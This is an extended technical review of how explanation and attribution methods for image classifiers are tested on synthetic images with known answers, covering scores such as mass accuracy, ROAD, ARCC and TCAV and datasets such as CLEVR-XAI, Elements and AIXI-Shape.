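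Two common ways to handle negative values are to replace them with zero or to drop their minus signs. Suppose a map gives +0.6 to a triangle and −0.4 to a distractor. Its mass accuracy is 1.0 with the first method and 0.6 with the second. Dropping the signs is better if the distractor has no effect on the network, because a negative value is then as wrong as a positive one. Rescaling the map linearly to run from 0 to 1 is riskier. If the values range from −1 to 1, every pixel with zero importance ends up at 0.5, so an ignored background looks half important.

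Sometimes the correct answer includes the sign of each pixel's importance. The review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describes a task in which the class depends on whether a circle is larger than a square. For the "circle is larger" class, the circle's pixels should be positive and the square's negative. A score that discards either the sign or the negative values cannot check whether an explanation meets this requirement.

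For colour images, most methods give each pixel three values, one each for red, green and blue, and these have to be combined into one. The way they are combined can change the result. If the values are 0.5, −0.5 and 0, their sum is 0, but the sum of their absolute values is 1. Arras and colleagues found no agreed way to combine them, so they tried ten and reported the highest result for each method on each score. This prevents a poor choice of combination from lowering a good method's score, but the results are best cases, and a user without a mask could not have known which combination would produce them.

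They also discarded the images for which Grad-CAM returned a map of zeros, where the mass formula would divide zero by zero. This makes a method that often returns such maps look better than it is. DFKI's catalogue also passes on a recommendation to score only images that the network classifies correctly and with enough confidence, because a poor score may otherwise reflect a network that never found the shape.

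### Null maps

The uniform map in the table contains no information about the network or the image, yet its mass accuracy is 0.25 because the mask covers a quarter of the pixels and so receives a quarter of the map's importance. In general, a uniform map's mass accuracy is $K/N$, so whether a given score is good depends on the size of the mask. In a 64×64 image, a uniform map scores 0.127 against a mask of a whole 520-pixel triangle, but only 0.003 against a mask of its 13-pixel corner. A method with a mass accuracy of 0.2 therefore scores about 1.6 times as high as the uniform map in the first case and about 63 times as high in the second.

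A null map is an importance map made without using the model, and its score is the baseline an explanation should beat. The uniform map is the weakest useful example. Random noise does about as well on mass, rank and AUC, and it avoids ties. Arras and colleagues note that simply pointing at the centre of a photograph does well in the pointing game, which checks only whether a map's highest pixel lies inside the object. *Learning a Saliency Evaluation Metric Using Crowdsourced Perceptual Judgments* (2018) reports that just giving central regions more weight markedly raised the AUC of some models of where people look. For drawn shapes in fixed positions, the average of all the masks would be a strong null map.

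When an image contains a single shape on a flat background, the strongest null map marks every pixel that differs from the background. Its mass accuracy against a mask of the shape is perfect, so no explanation method can beat it. Adding three distractors the same size as the relevant shape lowers this null map's score to 0.25. Edge filters, which mark sharp changes in brightness, also serve as null maps. In one task in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025), they matched or beat all the attribution methods.

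For a fair comparison, the null map has to go through the same steps as the real maps, including the same threshold.

### Testing the scores that need no known answer

Researchers can also use drawn shapes to check deletion tests and the other scores they use on photographs, which have no mask. They can compute these scores for many maps on images with a known answer, then see whether the maps with the best scores also match the mask.

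Domeniconi and colleagues did this for several scores, including Average Drop. Average Drop multiplies the image by the map, so that only highlighted regions stay bright, and measures the fraction of the class score that is lost. If $M$ is a map with values from 0 to 1 and $\odot$ is multiplication pixel by pixel,

$$\text{AD}=\frac{\max(0,\;f(x)-f(x\odot M))}{f(x)}$$

A lower Average Drop (AD) is better. The paper prints the masked score in the denominator, which looks like a slip, since the drop could then exceed 100%. A map of all ones leaves the image unchanged, so its Average Drop is zero, the best possible score. An existing score, ADCC, was supposed to fix this by combining Average Drop with two other measures. Complexity is the average value of the map, which penalises highlighting everything. Coherency is the correlation between the map and a new map that the same method makes from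 the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean of Coherency, $1-$Complexity and $1-$AD, which is low if any one of them is low.

Domeniconi and colleagues exposed a flaw in both scores with a map that is 0.5 everywhere except for one pixel at 0 and one at 1. Multiplying a photograph by this map halves its brightness, which usually lowers the network's class score very little. Complexity is only 0.5. Coherency is 1 if the two odd pixels stay in the same place. Without them it would be undefined, because it is a correlation and the map would be constant. If the class score did not drop at all, ADCC would be $3/(1+2+1)=0.75$. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, the map's Average Drop and ADCC were comparable with those of genuine methods.

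ROAD, a third score, resisted the trick. It removes pixels in two orders, most important first and least important first, and fills each gap with a noisy blend of its surroundings instead of a flat colour. The score is the difference between the two resulting outputs, averaged over removals of 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of the pixels:

$$\text{ROAD}=\frac14\sum_{k}\left(f(x_{\text{least first},k})-f(x_{\text{most first},k})\right)$$

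If nearly all the pixels in a map are tied, their order isn't meaningful, so the two outputs should be about the same and the score close to zero. But ROAD, like AUC, uses only the order, so when Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value in a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which turns a faint 0.1 into a strong 0.75, ROAD stayed at 0.71.

Their own score, ARCC, replaces Average Drop with ROAD in the harmonic mean:

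$$\text{ARCC}=3\left(\frac{1}{\text{Coherency}}+\frac{1}{1-\text{Complexity}}+\frac{1}{\text{ROAD}}\right)^{-1}$$

The score fell from 0.83 to 0.63 for the altered map. The formula works only when all three parts are positive, but both Coherency and ROAD can be negative. With values of 0.5, 0.5 and −0.25, for example, the formula divides by zero.

To find out which score best tracks the true quality of an attribution map, Domeniconi and colleagues drew six classes of shape, filled and empty circles, squares and triangles, on *Where's Waldo?* scenes. They randomly varied the shapes' colour, rotation, size and position, and included very small shapes. The backgrounds came from the same distribution for all six classes, and the test scenes did not appear in training. Four networks (ResNet18, VGG11, Swin-Tiny and ConvNeXt-Tiny) reached about 99% accuracy on the test images. The researchers then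 applied ten attribution methods: five based on class activation maps, plus LIME, KernelSHAP, DeepLIFT, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients.

They measured the true quality of each map by its cosine similarity with the mask, then calculated how strongly each score correlated with that similarity. ARCC had the highest correlation and Average Drop the lowest. They repeated the comparison on *FunnyBirds* by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023), where the reference score comes from removing parts of drawn birds. Average Drop came last again, but ARCC and ROAD were too close to separate. The evidence against Average Drop is therefore stronger than the evidence for ARCC, which had a clear lead only on its developers' own dataset.

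Cosine similarity is also a questionable measure. In the 16-pixel example, map A scores 0.93, map B 0.49 and the uniform map 0.50. The uniform map gives no information about location, yet it scores slightly higher than map B, which puts 70% of its importance on a mask pixel. Cosine similarity favours methods that fill the whole shape, and possibly the scores that reward them.

The masks may be wrong in places too. A network that distinguishes an empty circle from a filled one may well use the pixels inside the circle, which are background when the circle is empty. If the mask covers only the outline, a map that correctly marks the inside loses points. This example counts against the argument by Domeniconi and colleagues that marking the background is definitely an error because the background doesn't predict the class.

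After choosing ARCC, they used it to evaluate RefineCAM, their method for sharpening class activation maps by multiplying together the maps from several layers of a network. On ImageNet photographs, RefineCAM raised the ARCC of Grad-CAM++ from 0.37 to 0.51 for ResNet18 and from 0.47 to 0.65 for ConvNeXt-Tiny, but lowered it from 0.15 to 0.07 for Swin-Tiny. Multiplying values between 0 and 1 shrinks all but the strongest, which reduces Complexity. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the Complexity term and not from a more faithful map.

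### Fidelity scores and decision trees

A network with 99% accuracy may still use something other than the whole shape. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) avoided this problem by replacing the network with a decision tree, a model that reaches its output through a series of yes-or-no tests. Each test in their trees used a single pixel, so for any image they could take the pixels tested on the way to the output as the explanation. They weighted each pixel by how much its test had helped to sort the training data.

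One tree was trained on 50,000 images of circles, squares and crosses on black backgrounds, and a second on 50,000 similar images with photographs of textures as backgrounds. The trees had to predict a number that depends on how many shapes of each kind are present. They did this poorly, with average errors of about 0.26, but they can still be used to test explanations, because an explanation only has to describe how the tree makes its predictions, whether or not they are accurate.

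The researchers then used 2,000 further images from each dataset to check whether these explanations got perfect values on four fidelity scores. Faithfulness Correlation and Faithfulness Estimate replace parts of the image and correlate the change in output with the importance of those parts. Region Perturbation removes regions in order of importance and measures how much the output changes. Infidelity is the average squared gap between the change in output and the change the map implies. According to the paper, a perfect explanation should get 1 on the first three and 0 on Infidelity.

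| Score | Perfect value | Black background | Textured background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness Correlation | 1 | 0.79 | 0.30 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | 1 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
| Region Perturbation | 1 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Infidelity | 0 | 6.0 | 86 million |

None of the scores was perfect on average, and they varied widely between images. On black backgrounds, Infidelity ranged from 0 to 481. The researchers conclude that the four scores are too unreliable for real use. They blame the unfamiliar images that removal creates, which are more common on textured backgrounds.

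Some of the shortfall may have other causes. Region Perturbation measures a change in output, and the correct output for an image with only one square is 0.25. Erasing the square can lower the output no further than zero, so even a perfect explanation would not score 1. The weights are also open to doubt, because they describe how useful a pixel's test was across the training data, which may not match how much changing that pixel would alter the output for one image. The list of pixels is correct, but a metric that correlates weights with output changes could give a score below 1 without being at fault.

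These objections are a weaker explanation for the fall in Faithfulness Correlation from 0.79 to 0.30 when the backgrounds changed. The researchers built both explanations the same way, so the fall supports their view that the background affects the score, although the two trees were not identical. It is less clear how much of this applies to neural networks, because a tree's explanation consists of a few scattered pixels, while convolutional networks respond to connected patterns, and removing a patch affects the two differently.

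*F-Fidelity* tests such scores without needing a complete known answer. It makes deliberately degraded versions of an explanation method and checks whether a score ranks them in the right order. The paper also proposes its own score and reports that it does this better than earlier ones on images, time series and text. Computing this score involves training the network further and limiting removal to random masking, so that the altered inputs are no longer unfamiliar to the network. The further training does not depend on the explanations being tested, which keeps information about them from leaking into the network.

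## Tasks in which one shape decides the label

The most common way to define a correct explanation is to let one object decide the label and count importance assigned anywhere else as an error. The label can depend on whether the object is present ("is there a cross?") or on one of its properties ("what colour is the sphere?"). In an8Flower, a dataset in the review by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, some classes differ only in the colour of one part of a flower, such as the petals or the stem, and the ground-truth mask covers that part. Another dataset in the review puts letters and squares on a plain background, and the class depends on whether certain ones are present.

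### From the label to the map

"Only this object determines the label" seems to imply "only this object belongs in the explanation", but the argument needs several premises:

1. The generator assigns the label from the object alone.
2. Nothing else in the image is associated with the label.
3. A network that gets nearly every label right must therefore be using the object.
4. The network uses nothing besides the object.
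5. A correct map gives importance only to what the network uses.

The dataset's designer controls the labelling rule and can check the images for other clues to the label, such as the pixel count. High accuracy is then good evidence that the network uses at least part of the object, but it doesn't show that the network uses nothing else. Suppose a network adds 10 points for each cross and half a point for each square, because its cross detector responds weakly to right angles, and it reports a cross when the total exceeds 5. With up to ten squares in an image, it is always correct, even though every square changes its score. For an image with one cross and four squares, a map that reported these contributions exactly would have a mass accuracy of 10/12, or 0.83. Scoring against the mask would count the missing 0.17 as the explanation method's error.

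A network can also use pixels that don't predict the label to cancel noise in the object. *XAI-TRIS* criticizes most published benchmarks for excluding the correlations between object and background that make this possible. *Feature salience* (Clark, Oliveira and colleagues, 2026) questions a broader assumption it attributes to the field, that features marked as important must carry information about the label. According to its full title, salience rather than informativeness drives explanations. If this is right, a fair test needs distractors that stand out as much as the relevant shape.

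The generator seneca-img uses a program as its classifier instead of a trained network. The program searches a grid of cells for a given pattern, which the generator inserts into half of the images. The pattern is therefore certain to be the model ground truth, but the test does not show how well explanation methods work on learned weights.

### Finding a cross

Teneggi, Luster and Sulam (2022), in *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations*, built a presence task to test h-Shap, their fast way of calculating Shapley values. Each 100×120-pixel image contains a random number of non-overlapping 10×10-pixel shapes in different colours. The label is positive if the image contains at least one cross, and the mask marks the pixels of every cross. The researchers generated 8,000 images and trained a small convolutional network on 5,000. The network classified more than 99% of the 2,000 test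 images correctly.

The number of shapes, which is random, could weakly predict whether an image contains a cross. If the generator chose each shape's type independently from four types, an image with two shapes would contain a cross 44% of the time and an image with ten shapes 94% of the time. Each distractor would then be slight evidence for a cross. Counting shapes alone could not produce 99% accuracy, so the network must use the crosses, but it might also use the count.

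For this task, it is possible to work out what the Shapley values should be. Imagine adding the parts of an image to a blank picture one at a time, in random order. The output of a perfect classifier jumps from 0 to 1 when the first cross arrives, and later crosses add nothing. In an image with six crosses, each is equally likely to arrive first, so each gets 1/6 and the distractors get zero. (Erasing a single one of the six would leave the output unchanged.)

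Exact Shapley values for 12,000 pixels would take $2^{12{,}000}$ runs of the network. h-Shap divides the image into quarters and runs the network on all 16 combinations of visible and hidden quarters, using the average training image to fill the hidden ones. It drops any quarter whose Shapley value is zero or below a threshold and divides the others again, down to a minimum size the user sets. All remaining blocks get the same importance.

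Teneggi and colleagues compared h-Shap with LIME, Grad-CAM and three other approximations of Shapley values (GradientExplainer, DeepExplainer and PartitionExplainer). They used 600 images that the network had classified correctly, 300 with one cross and 300 with six. They scored each map by F1, the harmonic mean of the share of marked pixels that lie on a cross and the share of cross pixels that are marked. h-Shap had the highest F1 and ran ten to a hundred times faster than the other Shapley methods. Only Grad-CAM was faster, but it was less accurate. h-Shap did equally well with one cross and with six, while other methods did worse with one.

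Part of that last difference comes from how the maps were scored. Teneggi and colleagues counted a pixel as marked if its importance exceeded one millionth, so a map with faint values everywhere marks the whole image. Such a map gets an F1 of at most 0.017 with one cross and 0.095 with six, because six crosses cover more pixels. One of the two versions of h-Shap also discards the weaker regions before scoring, while the competing methods keep their faint values, which lower their scores.

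h-Shap also had the advantage of being designed for this kind of task. It assumes that one positive region is enough for a positive label and that all positive regions matter equally, which is exactly the rule that the generator follows. It needs a sensible minimum size too. On photographs of blood cells infected with malaria, its maps broke down when the blocks were only 5×5 pixels, because the network could not recognise a cell from so small a piece. The cross images show that h-Shap works when its assumptions hold, but they are a less general test of LIME or Grad-CAM than the ranking suggests.

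Presence tasks also leave half of the predictions without a usable mask, because a missing cross has no pixels to mark. The same is true of the missing bar in Tjoa and Guan's cells. Teneggi and colleagues scored only positive images.

### Questions about rendered solids

The relevant kind of object is always the same in the cross images, but in CLEVR-XAI, a dataset by Arras and colleagues, it depends on a question. Two questions about one image can therefore have different correct maps. The images come from the generator of CLEVR, a collection of rendered scenes for testing programs that answer questions about pictures. Each of the 10,000 images shows three to ten solids on a grey plane, in three shapes, eight colours, two materials and two sizes. The objects often partly hide one another, which makes it harder for a network to recognise a shape from the empty space around it. The network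 outputs one of 28 possible answers, as in classification.

The 39,761 simple questions each ask for one property of one object, for example "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The masks come from a second rendering of every scene, with the lights off and a different colour for each object. The mask for a simple question contains only the object asked about. A looser mask contains all the objects and is for checking that importance stays off the background.

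The 100,000 complex questions include comparisons, counting and spatial relations, and Arras and colleagues accept that there is no unique way to define the relevant objects for them. CLEVR represents each question as a small program of up to 24 steps, many of which pass on a set of objects. Suppose the program keeps the shiny objects, then the spheres among them, singles out the one sphere left and finds the other objects of the same size. The researchers derived three masks from such programs:

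- The narrowest contains only objects that the program has to single out, in this case the sphere.
- A wider one adds the last non-empty set of objects in the program, in this case the others of the same size.
- The widest contains every object that any step returned, so it also includes a large shiny cylinder that the program discarded when it looked for spheres.

Samek explains the premise of the test in *Benchmarking neural network explanations*, an article from BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute where he works. Because the researchers control both the image and the question, he says, "we know exactly what the model has to look at". The model was a Relation Network, which compares pairs of positions in the image, taking the question into account. The researchers trained it on the original CLEVR data, and it answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

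They compared ten explanation methods. BIFOLD counts eleven, probably because the results list Excitation Backprop separately, although it is equivalent to LRP with a particular rule in every layer. Guided Backprop and Deconvnet are gradient methods that block negative signals as they pass back through the network. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies Guided Backprop by Grad-CAM, and VarGrad replaces SmoothGrad's average with a variance. The table gives average scores for correctly answered simple questions.

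| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation Backprop | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| VarGrad | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
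| Input × Gradient | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Deconvnet | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

A map that marked all objects evenly, regardless of the question, would have a mass accuracy of about 0.18 on the target if objects were the same size and scenes with three to ten objects were equally common. Most methods score far above that, so their maps change with the question. The methods ranked in much the same order for complex questions. With the narrowest mask, LRP had a mass accuracy of 0.82, Integrated Gradients 0.67 and Grad-CAM 0.15.

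Arras and colleagues chose each method's settings, including how to combine colour values, by its scores on the same simple questions. Integrated Gradients reached 0.71 when the reference input was a uniform image in the average colour of the training set, but only 0.27 with the black image its inventors used. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended. LRP came first, which might raise suspicions because Samek helped to develop it. But its lead does not depend on fine-tuning the rules, since Excitation Backprop, which uses a single LRP rule throughout, came second.

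When the researchers kept only targets of more than 1,000 pixels, the plain gradient's score rose from 0.49 to 0.82 and LRP's from 0.85 to 0.91. Most of the gap between the two methods therefore comes from small or partly hidden objects.

### Ruling out the other objects

To answer a question about the tiny cyan sphere, a network has to find it, and that may involve checking that the other objects are not tiny cyan spheres. If so, a map that puts some importance on those objects could be correct, but scoring it against the target's mask counts that importance as error. Integrated Gradients puts 71% of its importance on the target and 97% on objects of any kind, so 26% falls on other objects and 3% on the background. LRP puts 11% on other objects and 4% on the background. Counting importance on other objects as error is especially doubtful for a Relation Network, which processes positions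 in pairs and therefore always compares the target with its neighbours.

Arras and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that most of the importance belongs on the target is open to challenge. They therefore repeat the test with only colour questions, because an object's colour can be read only from the object itself. The scores barely changed, with LRP going from 0.85 to 0.87 and Integrated Gradients from 0.71 to 0.70. They conclude that the network relies mainly on the target whatever the question.

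This answers a different objection, that the network might infer a property from somewhere else, such as a shape from its shadow. The masks leave out shadows, which the researchers acknowledge as a limitation. To answer a question about the colour of the tiny metal sphere, the network still has to find that sphere among the other objects. The evidence is also circular, since it consists of scores from the methods under test. A direct test of the assumption would have been to render the scene again without one of the other objects and record how much the answer's score changed.

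This problem affects the ranking of methods less than their scores. LRP scores higher than the gradient, and the gradient higher than Grad-CAM, whether the mask contains only the target or all the objects. But LRP clearly leads Integrated Gradients only on the narrower mask, and the two score almost the same when the mask contains every object. LRP's lead is an advantage only if the network really does ignore the other objects.

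### Conflicts with earlier rankings

Arras and colleagues' results contradict several earlier comparisons. Adebayo and colleagues scrambled the weights of networks and checked whether the maps changed, as they should if they depend on what a network has learned. The gradient and Grad-CAM passed, while Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM failed. In CLEVR-XAI, Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM do fairly well, and Grad-CAM comes last on both scores for the target. Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop are among the better methods in CLEVR-XAI, but they did no better than random rankings in an earlier test called Remove and Retrain, which deletes the pixels that a map ranks highest and trains a new network on what is left.

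Arras and colleagues suspect that the earlier tests are too far removed from the original prediction, because they alter the network or the data. The criticism is reasonable for Remove and Retrain, which examines a different network from the one that produced the maps. The conflict with Adebayo and colleagues may not be real, because a map that changes completely when the weights do can still be in the wrong place, and one that finds the right object may be insensitive to some of the weights.

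A third study had concluded that LRP and Guided Backprop hardly depend on a network's upper layers. Arras and colleagues, whose network had 12 layers, suggest that this problem might become serious only in very deep networks. They did not test a deeper one, so the good result for LRP may not hold for deeper networks.

### From pixels to named properties

In CLEVR-XAI, a question about the cyan sphere's material has the same mask as a question about its shape. An attribution map can show where the relevant object is, but not which of its properties the network used. Concept activation vectors are meant to show this. To find one for "striped", a researcher feeds the network a set of images with striped objects and a set of random images, and records the activations $g_l(x)$, the outputs of the units in layer $l$ for each image $x$. The researcher then trains a linear classifier to separate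 the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations of the striped images.

The usual test, TCAV, checks whether moving the activations slightly along $v$ would raise the score of class $k$. If $h_k$ is the part of the network that turns the activations into that score, and $X_k$ is a set of images of the class,

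$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k:\ \nabla h_k(g_l(x))\cdot v>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

Vectors made from random images usually score about 0.5. A concept that counts towards the class should score significantly higher, and one that counts against it significantly lower.

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Elements dataset to test such vectors against known answers. Each 256×256 image contains four objects, 48 to 80 pixels in size, in one of six colours, five shapes and three textures (solid, spotted or striped). Brightness, position and texture alignment also vary. The experiments need many versions of the data, so it matters that the program draws an image in 0.004 seconds, compared with 4 seconds for CLEVR.

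The dataset has 153 classes, one for every combination of two or three properties, such as "striped squares" or "spotted cyan triangles", and an image can belong to several classes at once. To be accurate, a network has to represent every property, since one that ignored texture, for example, could not tell striped squares from spotted ones. It also has to track which properties belong to which object, because an image of a striped circle beside a solid triangle does not contain a striped triangle. Nicolson and colleagues' network reached 99.98% accuracy on validation images. They argue that the dataset's design determines how each concept affects the predictions of such a network. High accuracy on this task supports that argument better than high accuracy on a single yes-or-no question would.

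In a simpler version of the dataset with every combination equally common, TCAV gave the expected answer for "striped triangles", with only "striped" and "triangle" scoring high across several layers. But the layers did not always agree. For "solid red squares", the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative one in the next, although shapes could be identified from either layer's activations with over 93% accuracy. Since a cross is not a square, the positive result is wrong. The layers split evenly between positive and negative for 5.5% of the combinations of concept and class, which testing only one layer would not have revealed.

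Nicolson and colleagues then changed the data so that only triangles could be red, though triangles could still be other colours. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" became slightly similar, and "red" now got a high score for "striped triangles". When red and triangle always occurred together, the two vectors were almost the same. The researchers call the high score for "red" misleading, because the class depends only on stripes and shape. They add that the network made no errors on the 2,374 test images that contained striped triangles, so it was unlikely to be using red.

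That inference is weak. If every red object is a triangle, a network can use red as extra evidence for a triangle without making mistakes, and still recognise blue and green triangles by their outlines. The high score might then be correct. As with Ross and colleagues' 5×5 images, perfect accuracy does not show which clue the network uses. Images of red striped squares, which never occurred in training, would help to settle the question. If they raised the score for "striped triangles", the network was using red.

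Elements can also test whether the vectors encode position. Nicolson and colleagues added classes such as "striped triangles on the left" and made separate vectors for stripes on the left and on the right. The left-hand vectors scored high for this class and the right-hand ones often did no better than random vectors, as expected from the class definition.

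## Labels computed from a formula over the shapes

If the label is a known function of measurable properties, such as the number or area of the shapes, a researcher can work out how much each shape contributes, or at least whether it counts for or against the prediction. A mask shows only which shapes are relevant.

### From a weighted sum to one pixel

The approach comes from Cortez and Embrechts' work on tables. One of their formulas is a weighted sum of three inputs between 0 and 1:

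$$y=\tfrac12\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_1\right)+\tfrac14\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_2\right)+\tfrac18\sin\left(\tfrac{\pi}{2}x_3\right)$$

They treated the weights as the correct importance of the inputs for any model that had learned to predict $y$. Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023), in *A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth*, replaced the columns of the table with measurements of an image $I$:

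$$F(I)=\sum_i w_i\,g(p_i,I)$$

Here $g(p_i,I)$ measures something about pattern $p_i$, such as the number of circles, and $w_i$ is the weight of that pattern.

For example, suppose each circle adds 0.6 to the label and each square adds 0.2. An image with one circle of 600 pixels and two squares of 100 pixels each has the label $0.6+2\times0.2=1.0$. Dividing each shape's contribution evenly among its pixels gives each circle pixel $0.6/600=0.001$ and each square pixel $0.2/100=0.002$. A square pixel is therefore twice as important as a circle pixel, even though a circle adds three times as much to the label as a square.

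A generator could instead give every pixel its shape's full weight and rescale the map to a total of 1. Each circle pixel would then get 0.0015 and each square pixel 0.0005, and the circle's share of the total would rise from 60% to 90%. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues say only that the positions and weights give a value for each pixel, which fits either method. Dividing a shape's weight evenly among its pixels preserves the shapes' contributions, but it is still a convention, because a circle that loses one pixel still counts as one circle.

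If the formula uses area instead of number, each pixel adds its own amount to the total and there is nothing to divide.

### Circular frames against square frames

Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, used area in a test meant for geoscience, where networks look for patterns such as clouds and weather fronts. Their 65×65-pixel images contain circular and square frames of random number, size and position, which never overlap. Frame pixels have the value 1 and all others 0. The class is the kind of frame that covers more pixels, which is the sign of

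$$Y=A_{\text{square}}-A_{\text{circle}}$$

Each pixel in a square adds 1 to $Y$, each pixel in a circle subtracts 1, and background pixels add nothing. In one test image, the squares cover 270 pixels and the circle covers 180, so $Y=90$ and the class is "squares". A map explaining that answer should be positive on the squares and negative on the circle. A map explaining the low score for "circles" should have the opposite signs. This assumes that the reference input is a blank image.

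The researchers trained a convolutional network on 450,000 images, and it classified slightly over 99% of 50,000 test images correctly. They then applied twelve explanation methods, including four versions of LRP. The others included Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values layer by layer, and PatternAttribution, which tries to separate the informative part of each unit's input from distracting variation before assigning importance. The table gives approximate correlations with the expected map on the example images.

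| Method | Correlation with the expected map |
|---|---|
| LRP, composite rule | 0.8–0.9 |
| LRP, composite rule with even spreading in the lowest layers | 0.7 |
| Integrated Gradients, Deep SHAP, Input × Gradient, LRP-z | 0.5–0.6 |
| PatternAttribution | 0.4 |
| LRP, positive-only rule, and Deep Taylor | 0.1–0.2 |

The table omits the gradient, SmoothGrad and PatternNet because these methods don't measure contributions to the output, as Mamalakis and colleagues point out. They report that the composite rule also did best, and the positive-only rule worst, across many images, but they don't print those figures.

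The positive-only rule comes last because it loses the sign. If $z_{ij}$ is what unit $i$ feeds into unit $j$ of the next layer, and $z^+_{ij}$ is the same value with negatives set to zero, the rule passes importance $R$ backwards as

$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{z^+_{ij}}{\sum_k z^+_{kj}}R_j$$

The fractions are never negative, so every pixel has the same sign as the class score. All the frames came out positive for a class with a positive score and negative for the rejected class. Deep Taylor gives the same maps as this rule in networks with ReLU units, but it returned nothing for the rejected class because it works only with positive scores. PatternAttribution also gave positive importance to frames that counted against the prediction.

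Excitation Backprop follows the same positive-only rule and came second in CLEVR-XAI, whose masks contain no negative values. A method could therefore discard the sign without lowering its score.

The composite rule applies the positive-only rule in the convolutional layers and LRP-z, which keeps signs, in the fully connected layers above them. It probably did well because this network compares circles with squares in the fully connected layers. If a network made the comparison in its convolutional layers, the composite rule could lose the sign too.

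Input × Gradient, LRP-z, Integrated Gradients and Deep SHAP mostly got the signs right, but their maps were noisy. Mamalakis and colleagues partly blame gradient shattering, in which the gradients at neighbouring pixels become less related as a network gets deeper. They also applied explanation methods to a network almost twice as deep, which counts atmospheric rivers (long bands of water vapour) in climate simulations. The maps from the gradient, Input × Gradient and Integrated Gradients were too noisy to interpret. That task has no correct map to check them against, so the result supports the warning about noise but can't confirm the ranking.

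In a further test, the researchers subtracted 1 from every pixel, which made the frames 0 and the background −1. They compensated by adding the sum of the weights to the bias $b$ of each unit in the first layer:

$$\sum_i w_i(x_i-1)+\Big(b+\sum_i w_i\Big)=\sum_i w_ix_i+b$$

The network's outputs therefore stayed the same. The maps from Deep SHAP and PatternAttribution barely changed, but Input × Gradient, Integrated Gradients and most versions of LRP now marked only the edges of the frames and assigned zero to their insides. Mamalakis and colleagues call such methods "ignorant to zero input".

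For Integrated Gradients, the cause is again the reference input. It was still all zeros, while the expected map for the shifted images uses a reference of −1 everywhere. With that reference, the method would have returned the same map as before the shift.

### Weighted counts on harder backgrounds

The expected map in the frames test gives every frame pixel the same strength. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues wanted to test the size of each importance value as well as its position and sign. Their AIXI-Shape dataset has 50,000 training images and 2,000 validation images of 128×128 pixels, each with up to two circles, two squares and two crosses. AIXI-Color uses only circles, in three levels of brightness. In most of the tasks, the network predicts a number computed from the counts of the three patterns, weighted 0.55, 0.27 and 0.18.

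TXUXI puts the AIXI-Shape figures on three kinds of background. Version 1 uses a regular pattern of black and white lines, and version 2 uses a wood texture. Within each of these two versions, the background is the same in every image. Version 3 takes its backgrounds from 5,640 natural textures. Each version has 52,000 images, according to the dataset record from the Universitat de les Illes Balears.

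In *Assessing Fidelity in XAI post-hoc techniques*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2023) trained a network on each version, achieving nearly perfect predictions, and compared thirteen explanation methods at their default settings. They scored the maps by earth mover's distance (EMD), scaled so that 1 is worst, and by similarity (SIM), where 1 is best. SIDU, like Score-CAM, combines the network's internal grids with masking.

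| Method | EMD: lines | EMD: wood | EMD: varied | SIM: lines | SIM: wood | SIM: varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backprop | 0.035 | 0.032 | 0.019 | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.245 |
| LRP | 0.053 | 0.032 | 0.022 | 0.099 | 0.094 | 0.202 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.064 | 0.045 | 0.030 | 0.077 | 0.073 | 0.144 |
| Gradient | 0.074 | 0.056 | 0.030 | 0.061 | 0.047 | 0.119 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.075 | 0.036 | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.095 | 0.143 |
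| Grad-CAM | 0.225 | 0.313 | 0.256 | 0.084 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| Score-CAM | 0.257 | 0.370 | 0.339 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 0.034 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.263 | 0.346 | 0.306 | 0.076 | 0.029 | 0.035 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.270 | 0.322 | 0.249 | 0.027 | 0.020 | 0.025 |
| SHAP | 0.442 | 0.310 | 0.281 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.041 |
| LIME | 0.460 | 0.387 | 0.394 | 0.025 | 0.010 | 0.015 |
| SIDU | 0.908 | 0.819 | 0.719 | 0.032 | 0.016 | 0.029 |
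| RISE | 0.913 | 0.823 | 0.302 | 0.031 | 0.017 | 0.039 |

Only Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM did worse on both scores with varied textures than with lines. SmoothGrad did worse on both when wood replaced the lines, but its EMD recovered with varied textures.

Most methods did better on the background that was supposed to be hardest. Replacing the single wood texture with thousands of textures raised every method's similarity score and improved every EMD except LIME's. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that the network learned to ignore the backgrounds because they kept changing. A network trained on one fixed background could instead recognise shapes by how far each pixel differs from that background, so altering a background pixel would change its output. Some of the importance scored as noise may therefore be correct for the networks trained on lines and wood.

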